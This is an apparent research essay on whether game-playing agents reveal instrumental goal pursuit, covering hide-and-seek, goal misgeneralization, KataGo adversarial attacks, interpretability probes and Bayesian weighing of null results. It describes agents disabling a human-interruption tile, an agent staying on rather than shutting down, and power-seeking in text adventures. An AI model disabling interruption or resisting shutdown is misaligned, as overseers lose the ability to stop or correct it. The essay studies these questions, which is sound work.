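*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) studies policies that language models generate for Gathering, on a grid with about 120 places for apples, and for Cleanup, a game in which apples grow only if somebody keeps a river clean. An agent in Cleanup can fire a penalty beam that reduces the shooter's reward by 1 and the target's by 50, and removes the target for 25 steps. Unlike a Q-network, a language model could suggest removing a rival as soon as it is given the rules. Such a suggestion couldn't be a habit learned through reward in the game, but the model might still be repeating a strategy from its training text.

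### Forts, ramps and surfing on boxes

The beam in Gathering has only one use, but the objects in OpenAI's hide-and-seek game have several, which the agents had to discover. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, placed one to three hiders and one to three seekers in a simulated physical world with movable boxes, two ramps and randomly arranged walls. Agents could grab objects and lock them in place, and only the team that locked an object could unlock it.

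Each game lasted 240 steps. For the first 40%, the seekers couldn't move and nobody received any reward. After that, every hider got 1 at each step if the whole team was out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers got the opposite. Players lost 10 for straying too far from the play area, but got no reward for touching a box or a ramp.

At first, the hiders ran and the seekers chased them. After about 25 million games, the hiders learned to build shelters by pushing boxes together and locking them. After another 75 million games, the seekers learned to use ramps to get over the walls. Ten million games later, the hiders were moving the ramps to the edge of the play area and locking them there before the seekers could move.

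Baker and colleagues thought this would be the final stage. But by 380 million games, the seekers had learned to climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the shelter. This worked because an agent could push itself without touching the ground, and a box it held moved with it. The hiders responded by locking all the boxes before building anything.

Locking up the ramps is probably the clearest example in these games of an agent acquiring resources to weaken a rival. The hiders had little use for the ramps, and started locking them only after the seekers had learned to climb them. In terms of Ward and colleagues' test, this suggests that the hiders locked the ramps because it kept the seekers out. But the change happened over millions of games, as training altered the policy, so it doesn't show that a finished policy would leave the ramps alone if the seekers could no longer climb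 them.

The designers supplied the ramps and locks, and made the locks so that only one team could open them. They didn't plan the box surfing, which used a flaw in the simulated physics and so counts as an outlet inside the game. Controlling movable objects would help with many tasks in this world, but in their main experiment Baker and colleagues trained the agents only on hiding and seeking.

The researchers tested whether the agents' skills carried over to other tasks by resetting the last layer of the trained networks and training them further on five new problems. The networks did slightly better than untrained ones at locking a box and returning to the starting point, at locking boxes in a hidden order and at placing boxes on marked sites. Although the trained networks had already built shelters over millions of games, they learned to build one around a cylinder slightly more slowly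 than networks that started from scratch.

This result favors learned heuristics. One might expect an agent that understood shelters as a way to block a line of sight to adapt quickly to a shelter with a cylinder inside. Baker and colleagues suspect that the networks' skills were entangled and therefore hard to reuse. Resetting the last layer also erased some of what the networks had learned, so the test may understate how general their skills were. The amount of practice also favors learned heuristics, since the standard network needed 132 million games, or nearly 32 billion frames, to reach the stage of locking up the ramps.

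### A button that disables the interruption

None of these games contains anything like a power switch. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike et al., 2017), a set of small test environments from DeepMind, includes one. An agent has to walk down a narrow corridor to a goal. One tile in the corridor has a 50% chance of holding the agent there until the episode ends, which represents a human interrupting it. A button elsewhere on the grid disables the tile. Pressing it takes extra steps, and the designers want the agent to ignore it.

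The incentives match those on the wired chessboard. If the goal is worth 50 points and the detour subtracts 6, pressing the button raises the expected reward from 25 to 44. A training method that compares total rewards should produce an agent that presses it, while Q-learning, which disregards later interference, should not. The agent's behavior may therefore be better evidence of its learning rule than of any general goal of continuing to run.

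The designers deliberately included a button that disables the interruption tile and placed it a few steps away. Disabling the tile would help the agent reach any goal beyond it, so doing so is a convergent means within the grid, although the test gives the agent only one goal. A policy can produce this behavior just by learning to visit the button and then walk to the goal, without any concept of interruption.

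The first premise is false for this game if any off switch counts. A defender of the premise can reply, as with the lost lives in Q*bert, that the tile only freezes a figure on a grid while the program controlling it keeps running. This reading keeps the premise true, but only by requiring an agent to protect the hardware it runs on, which no figure on a grid can do.

### Ambition in text adventures

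Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Do the Rewards Justify the Means?*, tested agents on many more goals. Their benchmark, MACHIAVELLI, consists of 134 text adventures, with more than half a million scenes, in which the player chooses a character's actions. They used language models to label the scenes for behavior such as seeking power, deceiving others and causing harm, and compared how agents behaved with how much reward they earned. They found some tension between earning reward and behaving ethically, and showed that they could steer agents toward less harmful choices.

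These stories reward different achievements, so an agent that sought money or influence in most of them would fit Bostrom's thesis better than one that only collected apples. But human authors wrote every option and decided which ones would succeed. If ambitious characters tend to do well, that may reflect the authors' taste in plots as much as the general usefulness of power.

Learned heuristics are also harder to rule out here than in a maze. An agent that learns from reward could learn to favor words that often appear in profitable choices. A language model has also been trained on a great deal of fiction, and might choose to seize the throne because characters in such stories usually do.

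## What one fixed reward hides, and the tests that bring it out

The reply's third premise is that a maximizer and a bundle of learned heuristics look alike inside a game with one fixed reward. Suppose that in a war game, gold buys soldiers and only victory earns reward. One agent gathers gold in order to win. Another likes gold for its own sake, and fights well because defeat would cut off its supply. As long as more gold brings more victories, both agents mine, recruit and defend in much the same way, and training favors both. Their behavior differs only when gold stops helping. If the enemy's last fort is about to fall and there is an untouched gold mine in the other direction, the agent that wants to win attacks the fort, while the agent that likes gold goes to the mine.

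Someone who watches only ordinary matches may never see that situation. An experimenter can set it up, and can also look inside the agent's network for signs of what it computes before it acts.

### Inferring a reward from behavior

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward that would explain an agent's behavior. Behavior in a single environment rarely identifies a unique reward, and *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) separates the reasons. A reward that is the same everywhere is consistent with any behavior, because the agent gains nothing by choosing one action over another. Shifting and rescaling the rewards makes no difference either, so an agent with rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in four places acts exactly like one with rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. The more serious problem is that two rewards can favor the same actions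 in the environment we observe and different actions elsewhere, which is why the two gold-gathering agents are hard to tell apart.

Amin and Singh give the example of an agent in a walled grid that always takes a shortest path to a square marked x. The agent may be rewarded only at x, or it may also get a smaller reward at another square, y, and pass through y whenever a shortest path to x allows. Both explanations fit every move. Amin and Singh then rearrange the walls. In one new maze, the agent's route reveals that it values y. In another, it goes to y when y is at most four steps away and x is at least eleven steps away.

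We can turn such a choice into a number. Suppose a reward loses 20% of its value with each step of delay, and the agent stays wherever it ends up. If it prefers y at four steps to x at eleven, then

0.8^4 × (reward at y) > 0.8^11 × (reward at x),

so y is worth more than 0.8^7, or about 21%, of what x is worth. Changing the distances again would narrow the estimate.

An experimenter who can rewire the environment at will needs only a few experiments to work out how much an agent values each part of it. To find an agent's favorite among 100 squares, Amin and Singh pair the squares and let the agent either stay on each square or switch to its partner. Each round halves the list of candidates, so seven rounds are enough. They find the least favorite square the same way, then offer the agent a choice between each remaining square and a lottery over the best and worst. If the agent is indifferent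 when the lottery gives the best square 30% of the time, the square being compared is worth 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Amin and Singh also simulated an experimenter who could only build walls. One square of a ten-by-ten grid was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. Even their best single-maze method misjudged the value of at least one square by more than 5. A series of mazes, each chosen to rule out as many of the remaining candidate rewards as possible, was effective.

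*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) proves that an agent's behavior in two suitably different environments is enough to determine its reward up to an added constant, if the agent chooses somewhat randomly and picks better actions more often. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a condition that an observer can check to see whether the environments differ enough.

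All these results assume that the agent plays optimally or departs from optimal play in a known way. Game-playing programs make mistakes, and an observer who forgets this will mistake blunders for preferences. Still, the results explain why the third premise is partly right. In one environment, even complete knowledge of an agent's policy can be insufficient to identify its goal. But one game can supply many environments, through new maps, starting positions and opponents. Such variation has already shown that some Go programs don't pursue territory for its own sake, because they give away points once victory is safe.

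### Keys and chests

An example is a maze with keys and chests, in which opening a chest uses up a key and only chests earn reward. A level lasts 12 steps, and collecting a key and opening a chest each take 2 steps. Of two agents in this maze, one values only chests and the other values a key at 2 and a chest at 1.

| Level | Agent that wants only chests | Agent that prefers keys |
|---|---|---|
| 3 keys, 6 chests | Collects 3 keys, opens 3 chests | Collects 3 keys, opens 3 chests |
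| 6 keys, 3 chests | Collects 3 keys, opens 3 chests | Collects 6 keys, opens no chests |

When keys are scarce, both agents earn a reward of 3, so training does not favor either. When keys are plentiful, the agent that prefers them spends all its time on them and earns nothing. This level shows that the agent values keys, but not how much. To measure how much, the experimenter could offer a choice between one chest and two spare keys, with both options taking equally long to reach. An agent that goes for the keys values each of them at more than half a chest.

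In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) ran this experiment with a neural network that saw the maze as an image. They trained it in randomly generated mazes with twice as many chests as keys, then tested it in mazes with twice as many keys as chests. The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it could use at most half of them. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys it already held, which the game displayed in the top right corner of the screen.

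Langosco and colleagues describe the agent's goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. They suggest it learned this goal partly because it found keys more often than it earned rewards. By Ward and colleagues' test, the surplus keys were not a means to opening chests, since the agent pursued them even when they could no longer help.

The training mazes may contain a faint clue to which goal an agent has. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses a similar game to compare the real goal with one that also rewards keys. With 3 keys and 10 chests, an agent with the second goal collects keys somewhat earlier than it should but still opens chests. With 10 keys and 3 chests, it usually makes long detours. A very careful observer might notice the early collecting, but changing the numbers of keys and chests makes the difference obvious.

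"Collecting keys" could still describe a goal or a habit, such as always walking toward the nearest key. Langosco and colleagues tried to separate the two in a small grid by comparing the probability that an agent was steering toward some square with the probability that a fixed routine was producing its moves. When they moved the target and the policy still went to the old location, the probability that it was steering toward a square was 0.9999. When they moved the starting point and a policy that had memorized one route got stuck, that probability was about 0.07. The method needs a list of possible goals and routines with a prior probability for each, and they acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger games.

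A trained system may not have a single goal. In another game used by Langosco and colleagues, the agent ran through a level to a coin that had always been beside a wall at the far right. Its policy came with an evaluator, a part of the system that estimates future reward. When the researchers made the wall passable, the policy ran through it all 114 times it got there, even though the evaluator rated the spot just in front of the wall highest. The policy seemed to pursue moving right and the evaluator reaching the wall, rather than getting the coin.

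### Rewards that pay for means

In the keys experiment, the reward was correct, but the agent learned to value a means. Designers can also reward a means directly. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) shows how much damage a small error of this kind can do.

Their example has three states. An agent in the common state tries to leave but rarely succeeds. When it does, it reaches the instrumental state and gets a reward of −1. From there it can stay or move to the terminal state, which gives a large reward and returns it to the common state. If leaving the common state takes 15 steps on average and the terminal state's reward is 20, a full round takes 17 steps on average and yields a total reward of 19, or about 1.1 per step.

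Suppose the designers mistakenly give the instrumental state a reward of 2 instead of −1 because good things tend to follow it. Under this mistaken reward, a full round earns 22 in 17 steps, or about 1.3 per step, while staying in the instrumental state earns 2 per step. An agent that maximizes it stays there forever and loses 1 per step by the correct reward, which is the worst possible result. The error does so much harm because the agent can collect the instrumental state's reward at every step but can reach the goal only occasionally.

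Marklund and colleagues argue that this mistake is easy to make when a program learns its reward from human choices. People prefer a clip of play that leaves the player in a promising position, even if nothing in the clip has earned a reward yet. A standard learning method assumes that they judge only the rewards in the clip, so it learns to assign reward to the promising position itself. Marklund and colleagues prove that under certain conditions the learned reward equals the expected future reward of each state, plus a constant. In an earlier experiment with such a learned reward, an agent playing Montezuma's Revenge climbed to the top of a ladder on the way to a key and stayed there.

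Marklund and colleagues also imagine designers who want an agent to shut down but accidentally reward it for steps toward shutting down. The agent might stay on to keep collecting those rewards. The researchers describe this as treating self-preservation as an end, but staying on would still be a means to the mistaken reward. An observer who saw only that the agent stayed on couldn't tell whether staying on was an end or a means.

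OpenAI's engineers rewarded OpenAI Five for intermediate achievements, such as collecting gold and destroying towers, as well as for winning. So we can't tell from its pursuit of gold whether it treated gold as a means to victory or as something worth having in itself.

### Making the prize worthless

Psychologists faced a similar problem with animals. A rat might press a lever because it wants food and knows that the lever brings it, or out of habit, because the sight of the lever has come to trigger the movement. In the early 1980s, Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson distinguished between these explanations with a procedure now called outcome devaluation.

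Researchers trained rats to press a lever for sugar pellets. Then, away from the lever, they fed the rats pellets and made them ill, so that the rats came to avoid the pellets. They then gave the rats access to the lever again but delivered no pellets, because a rat that received them during the test could learn then that pressing now brought something unpleasant. A rat that presses in order to get pellets should press less in this test, and after moderate training the rats did. Adams found that rats with much more practice kept pressing, which suggests that the action had become a habit.

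The procedure is easy to adapt for a program that searches. An experimenter could change the scoring in a chess program's search so that delivering checkmate scores −1 and being checkmated scores 1, while leaving its networks unchanged. Near the end of a game, where the search reaches finished positions, the program should immediately start avoiding delivering checkmate. In the opening, it would still rely on an evaluator trained under the old scoring, and would probably keep building a strong attack. The same program could then be goal-directed in the endgame and habitual in the opening. The test would also bear on the dispute over AlphaZero's goal by showing how much of the program's play depends on search and how much on learned evaluation.

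A network without search has no number to change, but an experimenter could train the keys-and-chests agent a little further in a separate room with one open chest and no keys, where it loses reward for touching the chest. The experimenter would then stop training and return the agent to the maze. If the agent collects keys in order to open chests, it should now ignore keys, even though it was never penalized for collecting one. If it keeps collecting keys, it either values them for their own sake or picks them up out of habit.

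The result depends partly on how the agent learns. When a Q-learning agent learns to value touching a chest less, its estimate of the value of picking up a key would normally change only after more practice in the maze, but an agent that plans with a model of the game can update that estimate immediately. The experiment also needs a comparison agent that spends the same time in the separate room without the penalty, because extra training alone can disturb a network's skills.

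### Why competence at many goals requires a model

An agent that adjusts its means when its goal changes needs some information about what its actions lead to. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that any agent competent enough at enough different goals must have this information, whatever its design.

The agents in this setting receive a goal as an input. A goal can be a sequence of subgoals, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between two such sequences. The depth n of a goal is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. An agent has a failure rate of at most δ if, for every goal of depth n or less, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. A world model is an estimate of the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state.

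The proof extracts this estimate from the agent's choices alone. Suppose that pushing a door opens it 70% of the time. We give the agent a goal it can achieve in two ways: raise its left hand and then have the door open at most k times in ten pushes, or raise its right hand and then have the door open more than k times. An optimal agent picks the more likely option. With k = 6, "at most 6" has about a 35% chance, so the agent raises its right hand. With k = 7, "at most 7" has about a 62% chance, so it raises its left. The switch between 6 and 7 shows that the door opens about 70% of the time.

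Richens and colleagues prove that the estimate satisfies

error ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

If an event has a probability of one half and the agent always performs optimally, the error is at most 0.1 at a depth of 51 and 0.01 at a depth of 5,001. With a failure rate of 50%, the bound at a depth of 51 rises only to about 0.14. An agent that handles long sequences of subgoals must therefore have an accurate model, even if it often fails.

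Success at one narrow goal doesn't guarantee this. An agent whose only goal is to get through the door can keep pushing. This policy is optimal whether the door opens 70% of the time or 10%, so we can't infer the probability from it. Richens and colleagues prove that we also can't infer the probabilities from the behavior of an agent that cares only about the next state, even if it behaves optimally. Neither result applies to AlphaZero, because it pursues one goal rather than many, and that goal usually lies dozens of moves ahead.

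The theorem also assumes that the agent sees the whole state of a finite environment with fixed probabilities, and that it can get from any state to any other. A single game of chess doesn't meet the last condition, because pawns can't move backward, though an endless series of games could. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of the state and to agents that act partly at random, provided their failure rate is below one half. It also shows that far fewer goals are enough, because the agent only needs to handle choices between two sequences.

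Real agents are good at some goals and bad at others. Richens and colleagues tested such an agent in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. It failed completely at some goals however long they trained it, but a simplified version of their procedure still recovered the probabilities with a low average error. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) certifies an agent's model one transition at a time, using goals that test that transition, so an agent could have an accurate model of doors and a poor one of keys.

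Richens and colleagues point out that their theorem proves only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan. To learn whether it does, someone has to examine how the agent arrives at its actions.

### Plans in a box-pushing network

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets on a small grid. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Bush, Chung and colleagues (*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, 2025) studied a network that had learned the game from reward alone. Its designers gave it no model of the rules and no search procedure.

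Bush and colleagues used probes, which are simple classifiers trained to detect one kind of information in a network's internal activity. For each square, the probes predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Both predictions were far better when made from the network's activity than from the board alone. Together, they formed connected routes from boxes to targets, often before the agent had moved. The network extended these routes forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and it sometimes abandoned a short route that was blocked in favor of a longer one. When Bush and colleagues forced the agent to wait five steps before moving, its plans became more accurate.

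A probe can find information the network never uses, so Bush and colleagues also edited the plans. They built levels with a short route and a long one, then added activity that marked the short route as unused and pointed the agent toward the long one. When they did this in the network's last layer, the agent took the long route in 98.8% of trials, compared with 27.8% for edits of similar size based on random probes. When they instead edited the planned route of a box, the agent pushed it the long way in 80.6% of trials, compared with 4.1%. The agent was evidently acting on the plans the probes had found.

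Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out part of the mechanism in another Sokoban network. Some of its channels, which are grids of internal values laid out like the board, store which way the agent will push a box from each square. The connections between these channels encode how each push changes a box's position, and they extend the stored routes step by step. An obstacle produces negative values that spread back along a route and erase its last few steps, so another route can replace it.

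The theorem about world models didn't require any of this, since these networks pursue only one kind of goal. But the levels vary so much that a memorized list of moves would be useless, and training evidently produced a planning procedure that works across them. A network can therefore compare possible futures without an external search, so the lack of one doesn't show that AlphaStar or OpenAI Five relied on habits alone.

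Editing a network's internal activity can also change where an agent goes. In 2023 Ulisse Mini, Alex Turner and several colleagues studied one of the maze networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese. They identified eleven channels that track the cheese's location, and they could partly steer the agent by changing the activity in those channels. They also found that the agent pursued different goals in different situations, which fits the finding that it often headed for the corner where the cheese used to be.

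### Look-ahead that loses to habit

Leela Chess Zero is a chess program modeled on AlphaZero, with a network that proposes moves and a search that examines them. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied the network without the search in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024). They selected about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved and a weaker version did not, because such puzzles are likely to require looking ahead.

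A probe could identify the best move two turns later from the network's activity with 92% accuracy, counting each player's move as a turn. To find out whether this information affected the network's choice, Jenner and colleagues replaced the activity on single squares with activity from a slightly altered position. Replacing it on the square where the later move would land lowered the odds of the correct first move by an amount that would cut a 50% probability to 13%. Replacing it on most other squares had far less effect. Jenner and colleagues do not claim that the network looks ahead in every position. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers several lines of play, but that this depends heavily on the position.

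Leela's network sometimes finds the correct move but doesn't play it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read off the move the network would choose if it stopped at each layer. In thousands of puzzles, the correct move was the favorite in a middle layer but no longer the favorite by the end. The network was still looking ahead in these positions, and a probe could still read the later moves. But 87.3% of the puzzles called for a sacrifice, and the network usually replaced it with a quiet move.

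Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the network had learned to prefer safety, which would serve it well in most games. To test this, they changed its activity so that it gave less weight to the opponent's threats. It then solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had got wrong in this way, but failed some it had previously solved. They also checked which moves Leela's training would have favored in these positions. The search that produces the training examples put 93.1% of its effort on the correct move on average, so the reward didn't cause these mistakes.

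This preference for safety is a learned heuristic, but the network also has a procedure that looks ahead, and the two compete to determine the move. Under the third premise, a system is either a maximizer or a bundle of heuristics, but Leela's network is a mixture of the two. When Sandmann and colleagues switched the external search back on and gave it enough time, the program found the correct moves again.

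### How to beat a superhuman Go program

The strongest evidence against the view that game-playing programs are near-perfect maximizers comes from Go. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes attacks on KataGo, a leading AlphaZero-style program, by an opponent trained specifically to beat it. The opponent's most successful strategy, the cyclic attack, is to get KataGo to form a ring of connected stones, then surround and capture the whole ring. KataGo doesn't detect the danger until it is too late.

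KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by adding positions from such attacks to its training. This almost stopped the original attack, but after further training the researchers' opponent won again. *Beyond the Board*, a summary from the research organization FAR AI, reports results against a network from December 2023. *Positional adversarial training*, a page on the project's website, describes a different attack, called the "gift" attack, in which KataGo needlessly lets its opponent capture two stones. The developers added positions from the newer attacks in February 2024, but *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports another cyclic attack that beat the updated network.

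| KataGo network | Attack | Positions KataGo searches per move | Attacker's wins | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the repairs | Original cyclic | 1 | 1,048 of 1,048 | *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* |
| Before the repairs | Original cyclic | 4,096 | 973 of 1,000 | *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* |
| May 2023 | Original cyclic | 1 | 118 of 2,000 | *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* |
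| December 2023 | New cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | *Beyond the Board* |
| December 2023 | New cyclic | 65,536 | 27% | *Beyond the Board* |
| December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | *Positional adversarial training* |
| May 2024 | Larger cyclic | 65,536 | 56% | *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* |

According to *Vision transformer*, another page from the project, cyclic attacks work not only against KataGo but also against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, SAI, Golaxy and FineArt. All of these programs use convolutional networks, which combine information from small neighborhoods of the board, so the researchers trained a program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. It came close to superhuman strength but still lost to the original attack. *ResTNet* (2024) combines both kinds of layers and reports that this significantly reduced the attack's success rate, which had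 averaged 70.44%.

A program that perfectly maximized its chance of winning would not lose these games, so the attacks show that KataGo is not such a program, but they don't show that it has no goal. A person who wants to win can also overlook a threatened group, and KataGo's losses look more like a mistake about which stones are safe than pursuit of something other than winning. More search cut KataGo's loss rate against one attack from 65% to 27%, as we would expect if it were trying to win with a faulty evaluator. But the later attack won more than half of its games even with the larger amount of search, so search often fails to correct the error.

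The attacks also show how little ordinary matches reveal. KataGo's misjudgment of rings had persisted through an enormous number of self-play games because its opponent was a copy of itself with the same flaw. The attackers exposed it by changing only the opponent, leaving the rules and the reward the same.

### What an experimenter can find out inside the game

The third premise is true if researchers only watch standard matches under the original reward, but false if they can choose the levels and opponents, devalue the prize or edit the network. Such experiments can keep the game closed, because the agent's actions still affect nothing outside it. Some also keep the reward fixed. The keys experiment, the attacks on KataGo and the edits to the Sokoban network all used the original scoring rule.

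An experimenter could use the same methods to look for a small-scale version of the behavior Omohundro predicted. DeepMind's small grid with an interruption tile and a button that disables it would be a good place to start. The experimenter could name a different goal in each training episode instead of using one fixed goal square, with some goals beyond the tile and others in front of it, and then test the agent on goals it had never received. If the agent pressed the button only when the tile was on its way, and stopped pressing it when the tile no longer interrupted anything, it would be treating the button as a means. If it did this for many unrelated goals, pressing the button would be a convergent means. The experimenter could use probes to check whether the network represented the interruption before the agent turned toward the button, and edit that representation to check whether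 it caused the turn.

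## How much the absence of such behavior in games weighs as evidence

The reply's fourth premise is that we learn nothing about whether the programs were maximizers from the fact that nothing happened outside the games. A null result, the absence of a predicted behavior, counts against a hypothesis only to the extent that the hypothesis made the behavior likely. If a perfect maximizer sealed inside a game would also have left the off switch alone, a program that leaves it alone may still be a maximizer.

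### A sealed game and a game with an outlet

The likelihood ratio measures how much a null result counts:

likelihood ratio = (probability of seeing nothing if the agent is a maximizer) / (probability of seeing nothing if it is not).

The new odds that the agent is a maximizer are the old odds times this ratio. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio close to 0 is strong evidence that the agent isn't a maximizer. The two cases below use hypothetical numbers and start from a probability of 50%, or odds of 1 to 1.

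Suppose a maximizer in a sealed game has a 0.99 probability of doing nothing outside the game, and any other agent has a probability of 1. The 0.01 difference allows for a leak that nobody noticed and that a maximizer would have used. If we start with a 50% probability that an agent is a maximizer, seeing it do nothing outside the game lowers that probability to 0.99/1.99, or 49.7%.

Suppose the game has a known outlet that the agent can use. A maximizer would probably use it, with only a 0.2 probability of not doing so, compared with 0.95 for other agents. The likelihood ratio is about 0.21, so a null result lowers the probability that the agent is a maximizer from 50% to about 17%. If the agent does use the outlet, the ratio is 0.8/0.05, or 16, and that probability rises from 50% to about 94%.

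Millions of games played by one program on one system don't turn a weak ratio into a strong one, because the games aren't independent evidence. The doubt behind the 0.99 is mostly about whether the software has a leak, and if it has none, a maximizer has no leak to use in any of the games. If 100 games were independent, each with a ratio of 0.99, the combined ratio would be 0.99^100, or about 0.37, and 50% would fall to 27%. Different programs come closer to being independent. Suppose Deep Blue, AlphaGo, AlphaZero, AlphaStar and OpenAI Five were either all maximizers or all something else, and each had a separate 1% chance of a leak that a maximizer would have used. Together, their null results would lower 50% to 48.7%. In the fourth premise, "nothing" should therefore be "almost nothing".

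The second case assumes that an agent that isn't a maximizer has a 0.05 chance of using the outlet, which may be too low for language models. Taylor (2026), in *Misguided power-seeking*, argues that reinforcement learning and the persona a model adopts can make it tend to seek power that serves no further goal. Such a model could competently carry out dangerous steps in a plan that has no plausible chance of success. If agents that aren't maximizers used the outlet 40% of the time, seeing an agent use it would raise the probability that the agent is a maximizer from 50% to only 67%, and seeing it leave the outlet unused would lower that probability to 25%.

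### Three claims that could be wrong

Even if a game allows such behavior and none appears, the result doesn't show which assumption failed. We expect the behavior if the program is a maximizer and maximizers pursue convergent instrumental goals, and either assumption could be false. People who worry about future systems also assume that ordinary training produces maximizers.

Suppose we are 50% sure that an agent is a maximizer and, independently, 90% sure that maximizers pursue convergent instrumental goals. Suppose also that the probability of seeing no such behavior in a game is 0.2 if both are true and 0.95 otherwise. If we see none, our confidence falls most in the assumption we were less sure of. The probability that the agent is a maximizer falls from 50% to 22%, while the probability that maximizers pursue such goals falls only from 90% to 84%.

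The claim about maximizers is about what an ideal agent would do, and much of its support comes from proofs such as those of Turner and colleagues. An experiment can't refute a proof, though it can show that real agents don't meet its assumptions. A null result in a sealed game is no evidence against the claim, because the claim implies that a maximizer will do nothing outside the game.

The absence of such behavior in sealed games is evidence only about whether these particular programs were maximizers, and it is weak evidence because it depends on the small chance of a leak. It is even weaker evidence about what ordinary training produces, since training could usually produce maximizers and still have failed to do so in these cases.

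Games offer good evidence about training through what programs did inside them, such as KataGo losing to the cyclic attack and the chest-opening agent pursuing keys it couldn't use. These examples are much better reasons to doubt that ordinary training produces maximizers than AlphaZero's failure to guard its off switch.

### What Omohundro committed himself to

Whether the null results refute Omohundro depends on which of his statements we test. Responsible Intelligent Systems reads him as describing AI "of the kind we already have". On that reading he was wrong, because chess programs have played for years without resisting anyone.

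Omohundro's Memphis talk gives this reading some support, since he said his argument covered "all the systems we have discussed at this conference". But he expected those systems to change "through the process of learning and self-improvement", so he was describing what they would become. AlphaZero learned only by adjusting the numbers in a network. It couldn't rewrite the network's design, the search or the training procedure, which its engineers had fixed.

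In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) predicts that the drives he describes will appear in "sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design" unless something explicitly counteracts them. He gives no threshold for "sufficiently advanced", so the absence of these drives in AlphaZero can't refute the prediction, and it is hard to test with any other program.

In 2016 Omohundro stated the claim as a conditional: if your goal is to play good chess, and being turned off means you play no chess, then you should try to stay on. "Should" here refers to what would serve the goal, not to what any program will do. The conditional also doesn't apply to AlphaZero between games, because a shutdown after the last move doesn't affect the result. The absence of such behavior in closed games is therefore not evidence against the conditional. It is evidence against Omohundro's chess robot example as a forecast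 of how people would build chess players, since engineers have built superhuman ones to which the conditional doesn't apply.

Omohundro's warning about chess robots makes an exception for those whose builders take special precautions. Counting a closed game as such a precaution, as a defender might, stretches the phrase. A chess program outputs only moves because its users need nothing else. If this limit counted as a special precaution, builders would take it without trying, and the warning would apply to few chess robots.

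The defense is also hard to reconcile with Omohundro's expectation that a powerful system would treat barriers as "problems to solve". If a sealed game were such a barrier, a powerful enough chess program should at least have tested it.

The difficulty goes away if we distinguish a barrier from a missing action. A locked door is a barrier to a person, who can push on it and may come back with a crowbar. AlphaZero has no action comparable to pushing. Omohundro's warning about barriers concerns agents that can already act on the wider world, and his exception for precautions is best read as applying to the same agents, so neither applies to sealed chess.

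### The charge that no result could refute the theory

These distinctions can look suspiciously convenient. In the online discussion that produced the story about AlphaZero and the computer's memory, the participant who raised the chess objection added that a theory that couldn't explain the programs' behavior didn't sound very useful. Another participant suggested that people might not have run the algorithms for long enough, which prompted the question of whether, and how, Deep Blue would start killing other processes if it ran for longer. A third suggested that a chess program either isn't fully goal-directed or has limited rationality or understanding of the world.

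A critic can argue that the theory of instrumental goal pursuit predicts nothing, because its defenders can explain away any null result. If a program leaves its off switch alone, they can say that the game was sealed, that the program had no information about the switch, or that disabling it offered no gain or only one too far in the future. If none of these applies, they can say that the program wasn't a maximizer or that it was waiting until it was stronger. Yet when a program tampers with something, they count that as confirmation.

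Arepo (2026), in *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, argues more broadly that people have used the term "instrumental convergence" so loosely that they may never have made a meaningful prediction with it, and suspects that nobody can repair the definition. Even the best interpretation Arepo can find is, in Arepo's view, a poor model of how AI behaves. Arepo also places the idea among sweeping predictions that people made before they had data, very few of which came true. Arepo describes the essay as a non-expert's work in progress, but the objection to the definition doesn't depend on expertise. The poor record of similar predictions is a reason to give instrumental convergence a lower starting probability, but it doesn't settle whether closed games have tested it.

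If seeing nothing is equally likely whether the theory is true or false, then seeing the behavior is also equally likely either way, because the two probabilities add up to 1 in each case. Someone who assigns a likelihood ratio of 1 to a null result must therefore accept that seeing the behavior in the same test wouldn't have supported the theory. In the case with a known outlet, the theory's probability could rise to 94% only because it could also fall to 17%. It is fair to say that sealed chess couldn't have counted against the theory, as long as one decides this before seeing the result and accepts that it couldn't have counted in the theory's favor either.

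The word "maximizer" allows a similar evasion, because any behavior maximizes some quantity. A program that throws away a won game, for example, maximizes the number of games it loses in that way. If we can choose the quantity after seeing the behavior, no observation could show that an agent isn't a maximizer.

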